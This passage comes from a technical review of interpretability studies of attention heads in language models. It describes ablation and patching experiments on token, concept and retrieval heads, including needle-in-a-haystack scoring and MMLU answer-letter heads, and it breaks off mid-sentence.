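Each prompt in the ablation tests gave ten numbered words, then began a second list with the first nine answers filled in. For example, the first list might end with "10. saumons" and the second with "9. capacitor" followed by an unfilled "10.", where the right answer is "salmon". The researchers built such lists for translation from several languages into English, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words and exact copies of English words. Another task, nonsense copying, used fragments such as "ence Camer".

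Each task had 1,024 prompts. The researchers counted an answer as right if its first token was right, and they left out word pairs that begin with the same token, since a token head could get those right without translating anything. They removed the top *k* heads on each list by mean ablation, using averages over 1,024 ordinary documents.

In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense text but left translation, synonyms and antonyms almost unchanged. Removing concept heads damaged those three tasks and left nonsense copying intact. The gap in performance between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads removed, or 8% of the model's heads. The model could still copy and capitalise English words after either removal. The other models showed parts of the same pattern.

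| Model | Training tokens | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | Nonsense copying fails, meaning tasks survive | Meaning tasks fail, nonsense copying survives |
| Llama-3-8B | Over 15 trillion | Similar, but capitalising seems to need both kinds of head | Similar, with the same exception |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion | Similar | Meaning tasks suffer most, but nonsense copying suffers too |
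| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 trillion | Nonsense copying and meaning tasks both suffer | Meaning tasks suffer much more than exact copying |

### How good is the double dissociation?

The result in Llama-2-7B is a strict double dissociation. The model without token heads does better at translation than the model without concept heads, and worse at nonsense copying. Both lesions remove the same number of heads, and a lower score on either task means damage, which is not true of the token-loss difference. The result therefore rules out a single shared resource behind both abilities. English copying provides a check for general damage to the model, which would have lowered that score too.

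The result for concept heads is much better evidence of a general function than the result for token heads. The researchers chose concept heads because they copied names, with no translation involved, yet removing them also damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms. They chose token heads because they promoted random tokens and then tested them on copying random tokens, so damage to that task was close to guaranteed.

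The paper plots every result as a share of the intact model's accuracy on that task. Guessing is not a problem with open questions like these, but a low baseline makes the relative curve much noisier. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points whether the accuracy is 10% or 90%, which is 9% of the lower baseline but only 1% of the higher one. Llama-2-7B was poor at synonyms even when intact, perhaps because most words have several. The translation and antonym results support the same conclusion without relying on synonyms.

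Word length could also have caused the split. The concept score is higher for heads that help with the second token of a name, so the two lesions might separate long words from short ones rather than meanings from tokens. The researchers repeated some of the tests in Llama-2-7B with words of a fixed length, using 256 prompts per task. The pattern was clear for words of two and three tokens. It was weaker for single-token words, because removing concept heads did less harm to translation. The researchers suggest that token heads can help translate these words, since the token is the whole word.

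The two abilities do not separate cleanly in Pythia-6.9B, where removing the token heads also damages the tasks that depend on meaning. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they point out that Pythia trained on far less text than the other models and suggest that its two mechanisms may be partly fused. Overlap between the two lists of heads may also contribute. The lists share more of their highest-ranked heads in Pythia and OLMo-2-7B than in the Llama models, and Pythia and OLMo are also the two models in which removing heads damaged the task it should have spared. Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion method would show how much of this damage comes from shared heads.

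The paper does not report removing random heads. Each lesion is a partial control for the other, because both remove *k* heads, but from different layers. A layer-matched random control would show whether translation is more sensitive than nonsense copying to any damage in the early-middle layers. That sensitivity could not explain why removing the other heads impairs nonsense copying, but the control would help establish how much of the damage to translation is specific to concept heads.

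The most important test missing from the paper is removing both sets of heads at once. The researchers say that English copying survives removing either set because either mechanism can copy the words on its own. If so, a model without both sets should fail to copy English words, and the drop in copying should far exceed the sum of the two separate drops, which are close to zero. Until someone runs this test, a third group of heads that copies familiar words remains possible. Because the test would remove twice as many heads as a single lesion, its random control would need to be twice as large too.

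### Changing the word or the language

In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, by a large margin. Removing concept heads therefore also removes the head that contributes most to representing which task the model should do. If the damaged model fails to translate "saumons", it may have lost the word's meaning or the information that the task is translation. Removing the top function vector heads also caused a large drop in accuracy on the tasks that exact copying cannot solve, so accuracy alone does little to distinguish the two lesions.

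The researchers separated the two kinds of copying by patching outputs between translation prompts. One prompt gave five examples of translation from Spanish to Italian, followed by the Spanish word "niño" ("child"). The other gave examples from Japanese to Chinese, followed by a word with a different meaning. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the Spanish prompt and inserted them at the end of the Japanese prompt, repeating this for each new token the model generated. Llama-2-7B then tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the word but not the language of the answer, so the concept heads' outputs must carry a meaning that the model can express in a language other than Spanish or Italian.

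The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, the same number of concept heads whose removal best separated translation from nonsense copying. It also appeared in Llama-3-8B and, to varying degrees, with two other language combinations.

Patching function vector heads had the opposite effect in one combination, changing the output language but not the word being translated. When the researchers inserted these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, Llama-2-7B translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

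This crossed result is good evidence that the two groups of heads contribute different information, even though they share their top head. But the result depends on the languages: function vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt did not make the model answer the Japanese prompt in Italian. Patching function vector heads worked best from French-to-English into German-to-Russian, the same combination where patching concept heads worked least well. The models also learned mostly from English text, so they may fall back on English whenever something disturbs the instruction to write Russian. A switch to a less common language would be stronger evidence.

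### Paraphrasing instead of copying

To test whether models could copy a whole passage, the researchers also gave each one a long sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* twice, removed its top 32 token heads (about 3%), and had it write the sentence a third time. The intact models copied it exactly.

The damaged Llama-2-7B kept most of the content but changed the wording. In the original, the narrator has "in many cases" caught himself borrowing light from a poet's "fiery orb". The model wrote "many times", moved the orb earlier in the sentence, and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B did something similar with code. Given a short loop that collects every second item of a list, it wrote a single line that does the same thing.

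These examples are single outputs that the researchers generated with some randomness, and not every model kept the meaning. Nabokov's narrator rereads his own comments on the poet's lines, but in the damaged OLMo-2-7B's output he rereads the lines themselves. In Pythia-6.9B's output, he finds the comments generally true and agrees with them, which is not in the original. With only 16 heads removed, Pythia's output stayed much closer to the text. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8B wrote code equivalent to the original loop.

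The damaged models varied just as much when they had to write out a list of ten English words. Llama-3-8B copied every word but dropped the numbers. Llama-2-7B wrote sentences around some of the words, such as one about the loud sound of an engine. OLMo-2-7B and Pythia copied none of the words. These results differ from the high scores for English copying because in that test the model saw nine correct answers first and had to supply only the tenth. Writing a list from the beginning also requires the model to infer that it should copy.

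The researchers chose 32 heads because removing that many caused paraphrasing without stopping copying entirely. A proper measurement would use many sentences and several values of *k*, counting exact copies and separately judging whether the meaning was preserved. It should also test removing 32 random heads and, separately, 32 concept heads, because slight damage of any kind might make a model drift from the text.

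### The comparison with deep dyslexia

The name "dual-route" comes from research on reading. Many psychologists believe people read aloud in two ways. They can recognise a familiar word as a unit and retrieve its meaning and pronunciation, or they can convert its letters into sounds one after another, which also works for words they have never seen.

Brain injuries can affect the two routes differently. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He evidently grasped some of the words' meaning but could not use their letters to correct himself. This condition is called deep dyslexia. In 1973 they described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people must sound words out to read them.

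*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* compares removing token heads to deep dyslexia, with tokens in place of letters. A model without token heads can still copy a meaning but not the exact tokens. The comparison fits nonsense copying well, because a reader who cannot convert letters into sounds should also fail to read made-up words.

The comparison with deep dyslexia fits single words less well. People with deep dyslexia typically replace a word with a related one, but the models rarely did this. They mostly changed phrases, and they still copied English words from a list accurately. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-3-8B still copied "visage" from its list instead of writing "face". A mechanism that carried only meaning would not favor the rarer word. Either concept heads also carry information about the exact word, or the remaining heads still did some exact copying. Removing both sets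 of heads together would also help to decide between these explanations.

The parallel with surface dyslexia is looser still. People with that condition tend to mispronounce words with irregular spelling, such as "yacht", because converting the letters to sounds one by one gives the wrong pronunciation. Exact copying involves no such conversion, so irregular spelling doesn't lead to wrong answers. A token can also be a whole word, which a letter rarely is. The comparison suggested a useful experiment, but the evidence for two mechanisms in language models has to come from the ablations and patching.

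### Evidence from later studies

Three of the same researchers, Feucht, Wallace and Bau, looked for the distinction in the heads' weights in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025). They used a well-known test that solves analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. For example, the vector for Athens, minus Greece, plus China, should be near the vector for Beijing. The nearest word was right 47% of the time with vectors taken directly from inside Llama-2-7B, and 80% of the time after the researchers transformed those vectors with the concept heads' weights. The token heads' weights instead brought out the form of words, so that "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing". The two groups of heads therefore extract different information from the same vector. Because the test removes no heads, it does not show which abilities depend on that information.

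In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads may develop out of token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. Şahin and colleagues report that Hapax, the model trained with little incentive to copy, still developed concept heads. Its token copying was so weak that six of its ten best prefix-matching heads made the right token less likely. Eight of the 34 tasks on which Hapax roughly matched an ordinary model were word translations. Concept heads can therefore develop without first being strong token copiers, even if some of them do start that way.

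None of this repeats the crossed ablations. The closest test outside the original team's work is in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, which zero-ablated repetition heads and examined 73 concept heads in later layers. It chose the concept heads by a different score and measured whether they represented the test items similarly in multiple-choice and open questions. Removing the repetition heads lowered the model's accuracy but did not degrade this representation, and it disturbed the representation less than removing random heads did. This is consistent with the idea that meaning survives the loss of repetition heads. But the experiment tested whether a representation survives, not whether an ability such as translation does, and the heads it removed may not be the ones that Feucht's team removed.

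## Retrieval heads and finding facts in long texts

The copying and translation tests used short prompts, so the model had little text to search. In a document of 50,000 tokens, it also has to find the relevant passage. In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues proposed that a small set of attention heads, which they called retrieval heads, does this by copying the requested information from wherever it appears in the text to the answer. The final version of their paper, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

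### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). One needle was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not answer the test questions from memory.

They scored the heads while the model wrote its answer. A head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. The retrieval score is

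$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens to retrieve and $g_h$ is the set of those for which head *h* gets credit.

Suppose the answer is the ten words quoted above, and each word is one token. A head that reads from "eat" as the model writes "eat", and does the same for eight of the other words, scores 0.9. A head that does this only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2.

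Each model took about 600 of these tests, which covered three sets of needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from four families, 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B with extra training on long texts, had 12 heads that copied at least one token of the needle in every context. Its weaker retrieval heads were active only for some needles or some words.

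An induction head can also get a high retrieval score. Once the model has written "Dolores", an induction head finds the earlier "Dolores" and attends to the "Park" that follows it, which counts toward the score. Only the start of the answer clearly requires linking the question to the needle. Wu and colleagues consider retrieval heads and induction heads related but different. However, their ablations did not exempt the strongest induction heads, so some of the damage may come from losing ordinary copying.

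### The order in which errors appear

Removing the top 20 retrieval heads from Llama-2-7B-80K left its accuracy on the needle test at 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after removing 20 random heads. With the top 50 removed, all three models in the comparison fell below 50%, while removing 50 random heads did much less harm. In Jamba, which combines attention with a different kind of layer, removing retrieval heads also did more damage than removing random ones.

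The first errors were incomplete answers, such as one that mentioned going to Dolores Park on a sunny day but left out the sandwich. These typically began once Wu and colleagues had removed the heads with scores above 0.4. As they removed more heads, the models increasingly invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. They suggest this order arises because each head carries a small piece of the needle, so the weaker heads that remain can recover only part of it.

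Intact models also made a third kind of error, taking the answer from the wrong part of the haystack, when their retrieval heads attended to the wrong passage. When a model invented an answer, these heads attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text, which contribute little to the output.

### What survived the removal

The invented answers to the San Francisco question were still fluent, and Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads mainly affect factual accuracy rather than fluency. They support this with examples instead of a measurement, and the examples with 100 retrieval heads removed are weaker evidence for it. Asked about a fictional desert with glowing sands, the model wrote about forest gnomes who believe that some other sand is "a key to D Vixen". With 100 random heads removed, it correctly listed the glowing sands, the stored heat and the rare minerals. Measuring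 the loss on ordinary text would show how much removing 100 retrieval heads harms general language ability.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model either answered directly or first wrote out its reasoning (chain-of-thought reasoning). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval heads removed | 100 retrieval heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
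|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MMLU, written reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |

Removing 100 retrieval heads hurt the model's ability to answer MMLU questions directly, without written reasoning, no more than removing 100 random heads did, so that ability survived. The direct GSM8K scores don't show whether the ability to solve those problems survived, because even the intact model could solve hardly any of them without writing out its reasoning.

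Written reasoning got much worse on both tests. On MMLU, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The damaged model often missed details in the question. In one problem about buying clothes, it priced trousers at $22 instead of $22.50 and left out the shoes.

Removing retrieval heads also made the model worse at answering questions about recent news articles. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, was between 55.4 and 56.7 when the model was intact or missing random heads, but fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads removed and 32.3 with 100 removed.

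These heads therefore help with more than finding needles. They seem to serve any task that depends on exact details from earlier in the text, including reasoning steps the model wrote itself. The results support the narrower claim that removing retrieval heads impairs the use of earlier text much more than it impairs direct answers from stored knowledge.

Difficulty partly confounds even this comparison. Removing 100 random heads lowered the score for direct MMLU answers by about 3 points and for GSM8K with written reasoning by about 24. Like the list of fifty words in the earlier example, a chain of reasoning gives errors more chances to occur, so almost any damage affects it more. The additional loss from removing retrieval heads instead of random ones is better evidence. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it was 12 points for 50 heads and 19 for 100.

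### Heads that read from the question

The retrieval score considers heads only while the model writes the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score them while the model processes the question. Their score for a head is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} a^{h}_{i,j}$$

where *q* is the set of positions in the question, $D^*$ is the set of positions in the relevant passages and $a^h_{i,j}$ is the head's attention from *i* to *j*. The score is the average share of attention that the question's tokens pay to the passages that contain the evidence. It requires no copying, or even an answer. To choose the heads, they used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of what chat assistants can recall from long conversations.

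In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the top 32 query-focused heads almost eliminated needle retrieval. Removing the top 32 heads from the older method did much less damage, even though that method selects heads using the needle test itself.

The two lists share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Random lists of these lengths would share only about one head and four heads, respectively, so the overlap is far greater than chance would predict. Still, most of the top 32 heads differ, and Zhang and colleagues describe the sets as largely distinct. One possible explanation is that some query-focused heads find the relevant passage before the model begins to answer, and that the heads that copy the answer could not locate it without them.

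A fixed list can also miss important heads because different heads copy different tokens. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met the copying criterion at any one step, but 238 met it at least once. They ran each step twice, first with the model intact to see which heads copied the token, and then with those heads removed. Removing them did far more damage than removing the same number of heads chosen from a fixed list.

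When Lin and colleagues removed only some of the active heads at each step, other heads began to copy in their place. When they removed five or more, the replacements included an average of 4.5 to 7 of the top 20 heads on the fixed list. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of removed heads rose to 20. This large loss is not surprising, because the procedure picks heads only after they have read the right token. The experiment shows that retrieval can move between heads, but not whether other abilities would survive the same removals.

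### Scoring what a head writes

Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who has been to France. The answer is "Yuki", but the model has to connect France with the Eiffel Tower to find it. A head could read from "Eiffel Tower" and write information that favours "Yuki". The older retrieval score would not count this head, because the token it reads differs from the token the model outputs.

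Gema and colleagues call this non-literal retrieval and test it with NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require understanding the needle rather than matching its words. The best head under the older score earned 0.97 on ordinary needles and only 0.03 on NoLiMa. In July 2026 they proposed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which measures how much a head's output raises the score of the right answer. The contribution from position *j* is

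$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_y$$

Here $a_j$ is the head's attention to position *j*, the bracket is what the head extracts from that position, and $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the right token *y*. LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text:

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

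where *n* is the length of the needle and *N* the length of the whole text. The fraction scales the second sum down to the length of the needle. A head's final score is the average of *S* over all correct answer tokens.

In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle sits in a 3,000-token text. The head contributes 4.7 from the needle and a total of 58.3 from the other 2,988 positions. Scaling the second number by 12/2,988 gives 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives an *S* of about 4.5. The head contributes 1.3 from a single position that gets only 8% of its attention. Another head might give the same position 30% of its attention and contribute nothing, if what it writes doesn't affect the answer.

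Gema and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on 800 new questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They used ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how much each answer overlapped with the right one. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, scored 0.401 before any were removed.

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads removed | 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
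| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Older score, ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Older score, NoLiMa needles | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The older lists therefore left out most of the heads that Qwen3-8B needs for non-literal retrieval, or ranked them too low.

Unlike the older score, LOCOS measures a head's output and compares the needle with the surrounding text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by making this comparison with attention alone. Removing the top 50 heads in that ranking left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148. Comparing the needle with its surroundings therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over the older score, and measuring the output accounts for the rest.

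The benefit of measuring the output varied between models. In Qwen3-32B, removing 50 LOCOS heads left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the attention-based list. LOCOS was also better in Gemma-3-12B, while the two lists did similar damage in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-based list was better. Removing 20 of its heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

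Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by patching, which inserts one head's output from a prompt with the needle into a prompt without it. The top ten heads by this method included only two of the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the LOCOS heads as collectively important rather than individually essential.

### Factual recall and arithmetic

Gema and colleagues tested whether the damaged models kept other abilities by giving them three kinds of short question. The models had to name the country a city belongs to, answer 100 questions about popular subjects from PopQA (a test of factual knowledge), and add or subtract two numbers. Average accuracy on the three stayed close to the intact level in all six models, although non-literal retrieval had almost disappeared in five and was severely reduced in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

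LOCOS also reached the highest peak dissociation score in all six models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B). Gema and colleagues plot these scores as curves instead of listing them, but the retrieval results indicate their size. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 LOCOS heads eliminated retrieval, a relative loss of 1, so the dissociation score was 1 minus the small loss on the control questions. Removing 50 heads from the older list caused a relative loss of 0.27, so its dissociation score could not be much higher than 0.27 unless the control scores rose.

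This comparison mainly shows that LOCOS finds more of the heads that matter for retrieval. If removing a list of heads barely affects either retrieval or recall, the list gets a low dissociation score even though it is no less selective.

The short control questions may also have made recall look more robust than it is. The ablation fixes a head's query at its average, which spreads the head's attention roughly evenly over the text. The important word then receives about a tenth of that attention in a ten-token question, but only about 1/3,000 in a 3,000-token document. The ablation may therefore remove much more information in the retrieval test than in the recall test. Placing the control questions after an equally long, irrelevant document would make the comparison fairer.

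Another objection is that LOCOS selects heads because they promote the right answer, so removing them would be expected to make that answer less likely. To address this, Gema and colleagues removed up to 50 of the lowest-scoring heads. These heads have negative scores, which means that the needle contributes less to the right answer than an equal length of the other text does. Removing them harmed retrieval about as little as removing random heads did. Recall and arithmetic also stayed close to the intact model's level, so the dissociation score was near zero.

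The control is weaker than it looks because a head can also score below zero by reading the needle and pushing the model away from the right answer. No one would expect removing such a head to harm retrieval. A better control would match heads by how strongly they promote the answer. The recall and arithmetic results more directly address the objection that LOCOS simply picks heads that help the model state any answer. If it did, removing those heads should have damaged recall and arithmetic as well.

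Removing the LOCOS heads also impaired the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though more slowly, so these heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 of them lowered accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, which requires the model to follow an object through a story, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Removing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test.

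LOCOS did the most damage of the three methods in only half of those combinations. In both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, removing heads from the older list lowered MuSiQue scores more, perhaps because its questions need both literal and non-literal retrieval. Removing the older heads slightly improved BABILong scores in three models. A list of retrieval heads therefore depends on the test used to find them, and a model that still performs well without those heads may still need retrieval.

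### Shared heads within a model

If each retrieval task used its own heads, removing the heads chosen on one task should not affect the model's performance on the other tasks. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, using the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. They built eight tasks, each of which required extracting one kind of fact, and chose query-focused heads for each task. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, they removed the heads chosen on one task and tested the model on all eight.

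Removing one task's heads generally damaged the other tasks too, which suggests that a model uses a common pool of heads for this kind of extraction. Anand and colleagues also restored the outputs of the removed heads, which recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability of the right answer. Restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads in the same layers did not help. But all eight tasks extract facts from one type of document, so the common pool may not be used for very different kinds of retrieval.

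Models trained on artificial data also tend to use the same heads as models trained on real data. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained the attention heads of two models on real or artificial versions of three long-text tasks. The retrieval heads overlapped strongly between the versions, and models that shared more of them with the real-data model usually performed better. But sharing these heads was not enough to match the real-data model's performance, because models trained on artificial data could use the same heads less effectively.

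Reading words in an image may use many of the same heads as retrieving words from a text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that handles images and text, for needle retrieval and for each of three tasks that involved transcribing text from images. Of the top 20 heads for retrieval, 15, 15 and 13 were also in the top 20 for the three transcription tasks.

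*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that the two sets of heads are separate, although the two studies' numbers differ less than their conclusions do. It measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads in at least one of the sets, and found 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL-8B. If the two sets are equally large, they share about half of their heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, so they are hardly separate there, and a little under a quarter in InternVL-8B. The two studies used different models and different methods for choosing heads, so neither settles whether the sets are separate. Shared rankings alone also do not show what removing the heads would damage.

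Common heads aren't necessarily specific to retrieval, either. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found that the heads most important for looking up a value by its key often matter for MMLU too.

### Counting facts one at a time or all at once

Counting facts in a long text is a different test because the model has to find several facts instead of one. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records of city scores through a passage and asked how many records it contained. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B either gave the total immediately or first wrote out the records they had found.

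When a model answered immediately, some heads attended to many records at once. Shan and colleagues scored these heads for broad retrieval by multiplying each head's total attention to the records by the share of records it effectively covered. For example, a head that puts 60% of its attention on ten records, and covers the equivalent of eight of them evenly, scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When the model wrote out the records, other measurements showed heads attending mainly to the record it was about to write. A head's score for targeted retrieval is its attention to that record just before the model writes it.

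Shan and colleagues removed the top heads for broad retrieval when the models answered immediately, and the top heads for targeted retrieval when the models wrote out the records. For comparison, they removed random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, retrieval heads | Qwen3-8B, random heads | Gemma-4-E4B, retrieval heads | Gemma-4-E4B, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer: average change in the count, relative to the true number | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
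| Written list: rise in failures to find the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Written list: rise in wrong final counts | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The loss of the ability to find the next record was fairly selective, but the final count was much more sensitive to random damage because small errors at each step add up, as with the fifty-word list. The failure to find the next record is therefore better evidence about retrieval heads than errors in the final count.

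In their main experiments, Shan and colleagues removed each group of heads only in the mode they had chosen it for. Removing both groups in both modes could reveal a double dissociation between reading many records at once and finding them one by one. This test would need groups of similar size, whereas in Qwen3-8B the broad group had 32 heads and the targeted group had 128.

### Retrieval heads in different models

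Most of the models in these experiments have some heads that read from the needle, but the models vary in how much they depend on those heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) used needles that contained a random five-character password and counted only exact answers. A head qualified as a retrieval head if its strongest attention at the answer position fell on the needle in more than 10% of tests, which is a looser criterion than copying. By this measure, retrieval heads made up 4.1% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B.

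Zeroing 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy from 100% to 0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 58%. Zeroing the same number of random heads made no difference in either model. Bayram calls this a double dissociation, but that requires at least two tasks, and the experiment tested only one.

Bayram also examined how retrieval heads use information about position. These models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Some parts rotate more per token than others. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left it at 98%.

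A smaller version of this intervention, which zeroed only the 16 slowest dimensions, was also tested for its effect on general language ability. It lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy to 88.5% but raised its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) by only 0.9%. Zeroing the same dimensions in other heads from the same layers did not affect retrieval. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 16-dimension version lowered accuracy to about 31% and raised perplexity by 10%, so the damage was less selective. These figures do not measure how removing whole retrieval heads affects general language ability.

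The score also affected which heads Bayram identified. The heads selected by the original score and by a stricter score based on copying had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B and only 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B. The main conclusion about slow dimensions held under both scores in the two models Bayram checked, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

Comparing individual heads across model families is less meaningful. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between the retrieval scores of base models and further-trained versions of them, but almost no correlation between families. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two models could have very similar retrieval mechanisms without any correlation between heads with the same number.

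Anand and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the effects of removing heads. They tested whether the tasks whose heads caused the most damage when removed were the same across models. The match was weak. After adjusting for the number of heads removed, the results from one model explained 2 to 15% of the variation in another. The models were more alike in which tasks lost performance, with 18 to 59% of the variation in common. Some tasks may be more fragile whichever heads are removed, so a large loss on the same task in several models is not enough to show that they share a mechanism.

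Retrieval can also vary between models without a matching difference in other abilities. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models that divided the same number of attention parameters among either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. Among their models with three billion parameters, the one with the widest heads scored 58.5 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, and the one with the narrowest scored 48.3. Their average scores on eight short-text tests were 50.5 and 49.7, respectively. This selective difference came from the models' design rather than from removing heads, but each model was trained only once.

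Tokui and colleagues found that models with wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the other models, despite having fewer heads in total. Most of these retrieval heads were present before training on long texts began. The smaller models with the widest heads averaged 5 heads above the threshold before that training and 6.3 afterwards, and all of the original heads remained. Wu and colleagues also found that long-text training largely uses retrieval heads that a model already has.

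## Finding an answer in the text versus knowing it

Removing retrieval heads makes a model much worse at finding facts in a text but leaves its answers from memory almost unchanged, according to both *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and the LOCOS experiments by Gema and colleagues. This is only a single dissociation. A double dissociation also needs a second set of heads whose removal stops the model from answering from memory but leaves its ability to find facts in a text intact.

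### How a model finds the right letter

Aviv Bick, Eric Xing and Albert Gu argue in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* that the multiple-choice test MMLU tests retrieval as well as stored knowledge, because the model has to answer with a letter. One question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and offers A (WPA), B (Access Point), C (WAP) and D (Access Port). A model that knows the answer is an access point still has to find which letter comes before those words in this prompt.

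In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads do most of this work.

1. The gather head (L16H22, meaning head 22 in layer 16) acts at the line break that ends each option. It reads the letter and the words of that option, so each line break ends up holding a summary of one option.
2. The aggregate head (L17H24) acts at the end of the prompt, after "Answer:". It reads from the four line breaks, mostly from the one that ends option B, and what it writes raises the score of the letter "B".

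To isolate these heads, Bick and colleagues deleted the last 14 of the model's 32 layers. In the last two layers that remained, they kept only the gather head and the aggregate head. This pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU, close to the full model's 68.1%. They then removed the two heads, separately and together, and measured accuracy on MMLU and average accuracy on six tests of factual knowledge and common sense. On those six tests, the model's answer is the option whose full text it assigns the highest probability, so it doesn't have to produce a letter.

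| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU (%) | Knowledge tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| Aggregate only | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| Gather only | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 39.2 |

Without either head, the model was guessing on MMLU, while the knowledge average did not move. But the knowledge average had little room to fall. Four of the six tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag) offer four options, and two (PIQA and Winogrande) offer two, so the chance level is

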